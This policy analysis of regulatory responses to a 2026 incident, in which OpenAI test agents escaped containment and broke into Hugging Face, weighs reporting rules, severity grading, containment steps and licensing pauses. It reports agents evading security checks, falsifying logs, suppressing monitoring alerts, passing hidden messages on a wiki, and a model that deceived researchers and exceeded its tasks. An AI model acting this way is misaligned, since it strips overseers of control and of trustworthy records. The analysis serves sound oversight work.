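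Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. In her view, pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether voluntarily or under compulsion, and does not require a fixed delay. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported her comments and added that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or its rival Anthropic would take enough time. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had also recently left. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said it too had temporarily halted some advanced training over similar concerns (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

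The first pause was too short, or at least missed something. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and again paused training of its most advanced models. This time it also stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The harm was trivial, but the escape came only a month after OpenAI announced its improved controls.

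OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. This is a better condition for resuming than any the NRC set in 1979, because it specifies both the fault and the check. However, OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition had been met. The company also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops, so these halts look more like a routine part of training frontier models than a response to one accident.

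On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI's stated reason was the model's own results, so the cancellation can't be attributed simply to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI in effect made the decision a licensing body makes when it refuses a release licence. This is the episode's strongest evidence that a developer will give up a product without being ordered to, but it doesn't show whether a company with less money, or one further behind its rivals,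 would have done the same.

### Washington's response

In the weeks after the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test had taken unauthorised actions online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and some involved agents leaking private images from ChatGPT users. On the day of the second pause, OpenAI said it was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had misused information from federal sites. In one, agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education but gathered only public information. In another, they reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being told to. Both agencies said they had found no harm.

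That week, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because of its lead over China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later, he and the leading developers signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

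Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions about the incident, and the Senate held a hearing on 30 September, but Congress did not change the law. A bill on AI safety reviews stalled after one senator objected. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry, and there is also a private lawsuit.

As of early December, no federal agency is publicly known to have fined OpenAI over the break-in, ordered it to change its testing or restricted any of its models. Gaps in the June executive order explain only part of this, because the Commerce Department had found a way to act against Anthropic just weeks before the break-in. The department is not publicly known to have tried anything similar with OpenAI.

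OpenAI had locked up the main model within days of discovering the attack, sooner than a federal order would have arrived, so officials could reasonably have thought there was little left to shut down. That argument was weaker by the end of September, after a second escape and misbehavior by agents on federal websites, among other places. An agency with the NRC's powers would at least have wanted to inspect the new controls before training restarted, but no agency had a clear duty to do so.

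### California's lawsuit

California acted more forcefully than Washington but more slowly than OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

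Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly built and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while misleading the public about its safety practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Much in the chronology supports his case, particularly the alert of 27 June. A defence lawyer would point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that noticing agents on an internal message board is not the same as foreseeing an attack on another company.

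The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI was not candid. California says the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry by answering subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If so, even a state with subpoena power has so far learned less than it wanted about what happened inside the company.

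OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He has a point about the shared problem, since several other developers have disclosed similar incidents and Anthropic also paused training, but that point is less relevant to the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

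California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, far less than the computing cost of the investigation. A court might reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order to end the practices. The order could matter most, because a judge would then be setting safety requirements for a frontier developer, with no specialist agency to write them.

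The suit may also make developers warier of publishing. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including one disclosing that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise disclosing less in future. METR expressed a similar fear about outside investigations in a footnote. But if the figures in the complaint are accurate, OpenAI was already leaving most incidents undisclosed before the suit.

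### How the record compares with the four responses

The table sets what public authorities did by early December 2026 beside what the companies did for themselves.

| Response | Public authorities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | None. The president rejected a slowdown | OpenAI paused some training in July and again in September. Anthropic paused some training |
| Capability-specific rule | No new rule. The June order on hacking ability came before the break-in | OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability and put stricter security around models of that class |
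| Retroactive requirement | None in force. California is asking a court to order changes | OpenAI extended monitoring to training and tests of existing models as well as new ones |
| Industry self-policing | The White House Accord, which is voluntary | OpenAI published reports and admitted METR on agreed terms. There is no public record of developers punishing one another |

Almost everything in the right-hand column is one company's policy, which that company can reverse. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, five months before the break-in. The other AI developers received no equivalent of the NRC's bulletins of April 1979, even though OpenAI warned that rival models would soon have comparable abilities.

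Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and politicians could treat it as a dispute between two technology companies. Washington's restraint is therefore poor evidence of what it would do after an attack that closed a hospital or cut off a city's power. Such an attack would have visible victims, and people who know little about AI would probably demand a pause.

The case is also weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that people depend on. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and restricting access to it inconvenienced only the company's own researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The copies involved lacked the safeguards on the version that customers use, and OpenAI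 reported no interruption to its products. If the commercial model had done most of the damage, someone would have had to decide whether to withdraw it from customers who had done nothing wrong.

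## The first days: reporting, grading and containing an incident

A regulator can't restrict a model until somebody reports a problem. No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to a regulator, and officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was. They had forced two models off the market a month earlier, but only by using a law written for other purposes.

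### Who must report, to whom and how soon

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
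- harm on a catastrophic scale, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

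The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its decision.

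The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

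The victim of an attack may have separate duties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that under European data-protection law, an organisation that loses personal data normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the authorities, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. An organisation that hasn't finished investigating must still report on time, but it can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

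Ortega (2025) proposes the shortest reporting deadline, in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. This definition includes near misses, which most of California's categories leave out. However, because the developer writes the claims, it could reduce what it has to report by claiming less.

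### When OpenAI knew

The table counts each deadline from four dates on which OpenAI could be said to have known of an incident. It applies every rule as if it had been in force and had covered the event, though this was not the case.

| Date OpenAI "knew" | Ortega's proposal (24 hours) | New York (72 hours) | EU code, cyber breach (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: around this time a team saw agents on the internet without permission | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
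| 27 June: staff traced an alert to the hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff found that agents had taken over the download service | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: investigators found Hugging Face credentials | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. If the reporting clock started on 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen eleven days before the break-in began, and California's in the middle of it. If the clock started on 20 July, every deadline would have fallen after the damage was done, and OpenAI's public statement of 21 July would have come in time for all of them.

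OpenAI could reasonably argue for the later date, because until then nobody at the company had connected the agents' activity with an attack on an outsider. But New York's test depends on what facts the developer had learned. By 5 July, according to OpenAI, responders had found an unauthorised account and evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. The next day the company told the service's manufacturer about the flaw that agents had used, following a long-established practice in computer security. There was no comparable practice of reporting the agents' behaviour to a government.

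A regulator that received a report on 30 June might still not have prevented anything. The report would probably have described odd traffic inside a test, which OpenAI's own staff had judged harmless. An early deadline helps only if someone at the office that receives the report can see why it is alarming.

### Why the break-in may not have been reportable

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. But the legal think tank LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the hack triggered the duty to report in California, New York or Illinois.

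Snow was clearly right about three of the four categories, because nobody was hurt and the losses came nowhere near $1 billion. Deception is a closer call. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside investigators found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though the agents made less effort to avoid humans. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, but not evasion of its own security, so the exception for tests may not apply. It would be harder to prove that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, including the evidence that agents had falsified some logs.

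It makes no difference in California or New York that the main model was unreleased. Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and both states' reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. In Europe, the model's unreleased status may be decisive. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, points out that the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report incidents covers only models already on the market.

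The European exclusion for pre-release testing applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was due to launch two days before the break-in began. OpenAI's technical report describes one GPT-5.6 agent copying rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. If the model was on sale in Europe by then, OpenAI could hardly call this pre-release testing, but it could still argue that the harm was too small to count as serious. Ortega's proposal has a similar gap because it covers only publicly deployed models, though he notes that developers could also write security cases for internal use.

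Another OpenAI incident shows the same difficulty with harm. For two months in the spring, the company's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web observes that no reporting deadline clearly applied, because nothing was stolen and no measurable harm followed.

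OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The most useful amendment would be a duty to report any escape from a test environment, even if it causes no harm. This duty would produce many trivial reports, but a regulator can sort through those more easily than it can discover unreported incidents.

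### What the first report should contain

California's form includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A regulator could open a case with this information but would need more to decide whether a model should stay on the market.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that to establish a cause, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent could use. It singles out the agent's written reasoning as valuable evidence that public incident databases usually lack. Some of this evidence belongs in the incident report, while the developer would keep the rest and hand it over on request. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face wants to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and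 what the agents did.

Publication would help other developers, but it could expose customers' data and working attack methods. In the first few days, requiring the company to keep the records is more urgent. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case suggest that a regulator should ask for records from systems the agents could not alter, such as the victim's servers.

### Grading severity

Nuclear regulators describe incidents and accidents on a common scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Assessors consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems meant to prevent accidents.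 The worst of these three determines the level.

Experts retrospectively graded Three Mile Island at level 5 because of the damage to its core, although very little radiation reached the public. Under California's categories, by contrast, an AI developer can lose most of its safety barriers and have nothing to report unless somebody is hurt or the model has deceived it. Ratings on the nuclear scale can be too low in the first days. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and after a month at 7. The agency also designed the scale to tell the public how serious an event is, and a level does not by itself require a regulator to do anything.

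*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for AI that ties the grade to a response. Its eight criteria sort incidents into "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, and "discard". An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls within the rules. Three kinds of incident are then escalated whether or not anyone has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For all other incidents, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it can be reversed. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

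Under these criteria, the Hugging Face break-in as it looked on 20 July would be graded "escalate", regardless of how severe the harm was, because AI agents caused it, no exclusion applies, and the agents had been operating outside OpenAI's control for days. The grade on 27 June is less clear, because the agents had taken over a service inside OpenAI's network but the company could still have stopped the run. An assessor who did not consider that a loss of control would probably have graded it "alert" under the near-miss criterion. Even that grade would have meant that people outside the company learned of the event two weeks before the attack.

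The phrase "loss of developer control" needs a tighter definition. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". A coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work rated only "alert", even though nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. It is also doubtful that a break-in by one American company's agents at another needed international coordination more than it needed a capable national agency.

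Their criterion for patterns may be the most useful part. It groups incidents that share a cause and grades them together, as EU rules already require banks to do with related computer failures. The 80 or more losses of control that California alleges may each have been minor, but together they would be serious if they had a common cause. The regulator can see such a pattern only if it hears about all of the incidents.

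### Containment, from the mildest step to the strongest

Once officials have a rough idea of the severity, they have to stop the harm, usually before anyone understands the cause. For a hosted model, the options range from monitoring it more closely to cutting off all access to it.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Whom it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | One credible report or unexplained alert | Mainly the developer, which pays for it. Users lose some privacy |
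| Switching off one function, such as internet access | A good idea of how the harm happens | Customers who rely on that function |
| Limiting users | Signs that the danger depends on who is using the model, and a way to check who they are | Everyone left off the list |
| Withdrawing the model | Signs that its safeguards have failed and that milder steps won't hold | Every customer |
| Securing the weights | Signs that the model is dangerous in the developer's own hands, or that someone may steal it | The developer's researchers, and customers if the model is on sale |

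A stronger containment step can be less disruptive than a weaker one. Locking up OpenAI's research model affected no customers, but switching off internet access for a popular commercial agent could interrupt thousands of businesses.

Monitoring may be enough for a model on sale. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for customer products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. These results suggest that the same model can need very different treatment in the laboratory and on the market, though a regulator would want to repeat the tests before relying on them.

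Switching off a function works only if the agents have no other way to do the same thing, as OpenAI's short-lived repairs in early July showed. In a much broader response on 20 July, the company's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the test environment.

Withdrawing a model from customers leaves the developer free to keep using it. If the danger arises in testing, as it did at OpenAI, an order has to cover internal work as well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily paused some internal work with Astra until security was stronger. Securing the weights is a further step, and it requires a complete inventory of copies. OpenAI moved copies of the research model into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys, but it had at first overlooked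 the copy it shut down on 29 July.

Containment can also destroy evidence, because the quickest way to clean a compromised computer is to wipe it. HSF Kramer advises victims to take particular care to preserve records of what an agent did. The files that revealed OpenAI's own role were available because staff had preserved them from an outside account the agents used for storage. A regulator should therefore first tell a developer to copy the logs, even if it orders nothing else.

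### Why open-weight models allow almost none of this

All five steps depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot see what they do with it, switch off a function or choose who uses it. Withdrawing the model removes only the official download, and securing the weights is pointless when strangers already have copies. Officials can ask download sites and cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which slows its spread among people who comply. Otherwise they have to protect the likely targets, for example by warning hospitals about a flaw that the model can exploit.

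Open-weight models can also help the people responding to an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruders' code with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. An order removing such models from download sites might therefore hinder law-abiding victims more than attackers who kept their copies.

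### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The US government used the fourth step, withdrawal, in June 2026. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards on its hacking abilities, and restricted its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, to approved users. The Commerce Department and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable beforehand and had not told Anthropic to hold it back.

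Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in some software code. According to *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Amazon shared the result with Anthropic, and an independent security expert was not very concerned about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to administration officials on a call arranged for other reasons. The officials believed Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They phoned Anthropic and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users, with little explanation. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor but did not persuade them.

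With President Trump's approval, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June. Its directive suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that this meant the company could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied that this was the point.

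American customers thus lost both models under an order that formally applied only to foreigners. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, urged the administration to restore Fable, arguing that its loss hurt defenders more than attackers. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight, and leaders at that month's G7 summit reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee "trusted partners" access to such models. In the same week, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model that it described as at the frontier and that no American order could have withdrawn.

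The government had a case for acting. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If the jailbreak was real, hackers could have started using it within hours, and checking Amazon's result properly might have taken days. Withdrawing a hosted model is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. The July break-in involved another company's models, but it showed that officials were right to take the hacking abilities of frontier models seriously.

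Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the main legal criticism, which is that Congress had never created a power to take AI models off the market and the department used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. It also calls the decision arbitrary because there was no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. The administration's motives were hard to judge because it had been in dispute with Anthropic for months. Export law also gives companies little protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the department's controls, exempts decisions under it from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review.

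The criticism of the method is stronger than the criticism of the decision to intervene. A court might well accept that export controls can cover a model with serious hacking abilities. Using a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans is much harder to defend when officials apparently intended that result. The law they chose also limited them to a blunt measure. A power to order extra monitoring, or to restrict Fable's work on software flaws for a week, would have suited the evidence better.

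The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. Within a week, the two sides began discussing a more useful test based on common measures for jailbreaks, covering how far the safeguards had failed, what abilities this exposed and what the practical consequences were. Both models were available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

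### Acting on an unverified report and waiting for certainty

The June order and OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its hacking test continue were nearly opposite errors. Officials withdrew two models because of one disputed finding, while OpenAI's staff let the agents continue despite an alert they had correctly traced.

When a regulator moves too fast, the evidence usually comes from a single source that nobody independent has checked, and the developer has not seen enough of it to reply. The regulator's order covers more than the suspected fault, as when officials withdrew Mythos over a report about Fable. Nobody can say what finding would lead the regulator to lift the order.

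Other signs suggest that responders are waiting too long. The same behaviour comes back after a repair, as it did at OpenAI on 8 July. Staff explain each alert separately, and the people who know the details lack the authority to stop the work. Outsiders keep discovering incidents before the company discloses them. Investigators put off containment until they can prove who was responsible, although they could cut an agent's internet access without knowing that.

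Either error can be the worse one, so the response should depend on how disruptive the step is and whether officials can undo it. One unverified report is enough to justify preserving logs and adding monitoring for a few days. Officials should withdraw a model that millions of people use only after a second team has reproduced the finding, unless the threatened harm is both grave and imminent. Pausing OpenAI's test on 27 June would have been an easy decision by this standard, because it would have delayed some results but interrupted no customer's work.

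## Whether to pause licensing, and how to end a pause

Containment deals only with the model that caused an incident. Other models may have the same fault, and in the first weeks nobody can say which. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to keep issuing licences while investigators look for the cause. If it pauses licensing, it also has to decide what the pause covers, which law to base it on and what will end it.

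### What a pause can stop

The mildest pause stops new licences and leaves every approved model on sale. If the law licenses developers rather than individual models, the regulator may also have to stop releases, because a licensed company could otherwise launch its next model during the pause. A halt to training keeps developers from building anything stronger but lets them keep using the models they have. A halt to internal use goes furthest. It would have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a ban on releases would not. It is also the hardest to enforce. Customers would not notice a breach, so the regulator would need inspectors inside the company or access to its computing records.

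A pause order could cover only the company that had the accident, every company using the same training method or test software, or every developer above a certain size. A broad order is safer if the fault turns out to be common, but companies that had no part in the accident will probably sue.

### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started an oil leak that lasted until July. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits and barred officials from considering new applications, but let wells already producing oil continue. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for offshore rigs, sued on 7 June. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order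 on 22 June.

The law let Salazar suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but he had explained his decision badly. Feldman (2010), the judge in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, found that the department had not justified a blanket halt or estimated how long the new safety measures would take. Its ban began at 500 feet, but the risks it discussed concerned depths over 1,000 feet. According to ELR's case summary, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), nothing suggested that Salazar had considered any alternatives. The department had also claimed that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but the draft they reviewed had proposed a narrower halt. Five of them, with three other experts, publicly rejected the blanket version.

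Both sides compared the rigs to aircraft. Feldman asked whether every aeroplane was dangerous because one had been. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, replied in its *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that after a 747 crashed the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. But a 747 fleet is one type of aircraft, and Salazar had stopped rigs of many designs. An AI regulator would also have trouble deciding what counts as a type. It might be a family of models, a training method, or a piece of test software that several companies use.

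The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticises the ruling for ignoring the emergency and Congress's intent that officials suspend drilling when protecting the environment required it. The criticism is fair, since oil was still pouring into the Gulf. But the department could easily have explained the 500-foot limit and described its expert review accurately.

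On 8 July an appeals court refused to revive the order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Inc v. Salazar et al* (2010). Four days later Salazar issued a second order, which defined the banned drilling by equipment instead of depth and gave fuller reasons, including a shortage of ships and crews to fight another spill. Drilling companies called it nearly identical to the first, according to Courthouse News. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs. In April 2013 the appeals court reversed the contempt finding 2–1. Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium* reports that the majority called the second order a successful "end-run", while the dissenting judge thought it threatened the courts' power to enforce their orders.

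Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October 2010, 137 days after the first began and some weeks before it was due to expire. But it was 28 February 2011 before the department approved a new well of the kind it had halted. Its new rules sensibly required an operator to show that it could contain a blowout on the deep seabed, a condition nobody had stated when the first order began in May. The industry had to build the equipment before operators could meet that condition.

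### German reactors, 2011

On 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany would shut its seven oldest working reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17 reactors in the country. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service and stayed shut. State authorities ordered the shutdowns at the federal government's request, under a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary halt when a plant breaches its licence or its radiation may endanger people or property.

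The energy company RWE shut its plant at Biblis, in the state of Hesse, and sued. On 27 February 2013 the state's highest administrative court held the orders unlawful because officials had not given RWE a hearing first and had not identified a danger at Biblis that met the clause's test. That December, the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

None of the eight reactors ran again despite RWE's victory, because parliament had changed the law in the summer of 2011. The technical review, finished that May, had found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. But a separate commission on ethics recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and the government followed that recommendation. The three-month pause therefore ended in a permanent closure that did not depend on any plant failing a test.

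The case against the German orders was stronger than the case against Salazar's. Salazar had a suitable power and used it carelessly, whereas the German clause applied only where there was a danger at the plant itself. An AI law with a similar clause would let a regulator stop a developer whose agents had escaped, but perhaps not a rival with similar agents and no known incident. If legislators want precautionary pauses, they should authorise them expressly and keep them short.

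### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered changes to pilots' instructions and let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December the agency estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

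China grounded the type the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA did not act until 13 March, when it issued an emergency order after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link between the two crashes. Other Boeing models kept flying, so passengers could still travel.

The order had no end date. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly, and airlines had to retrain their pilots. The work grew under closer review, as FAA pilots found another computer fault in a simulator in June 2019 and engineers later raised concerns about the wiring. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

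This was the best designed of the three pauses, because it covered one product with a known fault and ended when the manufacturer had fixed that fault. But the regulator should have imposed it one crash earlier, instead of relying on new instructions to pilots when its own analysts expected more deaths.

### Choosing an exit condition

An order with only an end date, like the drilling and German orders, lets companies wait for it to expire without fixing anything. If an order sets only conditions for ending the pause, as the Boeing order did, the pause can drag on. This happened with the NRC's pause after Three Mile Island and with a US halt in funding for some pathogen research from 2014 to 2017.

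An AI regulator could set both a condition for ending a pause and an expiry date. Suppose agents escape through a flaw in test software that five developers share. The regulator could stop approving new agents from those five, then resume approvals for each developer once outside testers had spent two weeks trying and failing to get out of its repaired system. A developer that fixed the flaw quickly would not have to wait for slower ones. The pause would lapse after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons.

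Investigators may never find the cause, particularly if the fault lies in how a model reasons. In that case, the regulator could resume licensing in steps, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it licensed reactors to run at 5 per cent of capacity. It might license a new model for a few hundred customers, monitor it closely, and widen access if nothing went wrong.

### Arguments for and against pausing after an AI incident

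Developers train frontier models in similar ways, and several have disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, so they may share a flaw that none of them knows about. Approving another model could spread that flaw. Opponents can rightly object that a halt to new licences would leave much of the immediate risk in place, because flawed models already on sale would keep running. But new models are usually more capable, so the same flaw could do more damage in them.

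A pause also gives investigators time and the company a reason to cooperate, but only if someone is ready to investigate. After Three Mile Island, the NRC was slow to choose a leader for its main inquiry. If an AI regulator were that slow, it would hold up the industry while it hired staff.

Withdrawing a model would harm the people who depend on it. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one model, for example, could not replace it quickly. This is a strong argument against withdrawing models, but it has little force against refusing to license new ones, because existing customers would keep what they have. They would still miss improvements, and these would include security fixes if the regulator treated every update as a new model, so the pause order should exempt those fixes.

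Foreign competition is a harder problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A licensing regime can bar foreign models from its own market, but it cannot stop their development or recall open-weight copies. Amodei also argues that China is not a reason to do nothing, because the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Whether the lead is large enough for a pause depends on how long the pause lasts.

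### How much model progress a pause would cost

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a pause that completely halted progress would forgo about 1.2 points for each month it lasted.

That rate may already be too low. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The last column therefore doubles the rate, on the rough assumption that the index would also rise twice as fast.

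| Historical pause | Length | Points at 14 a year | Points at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
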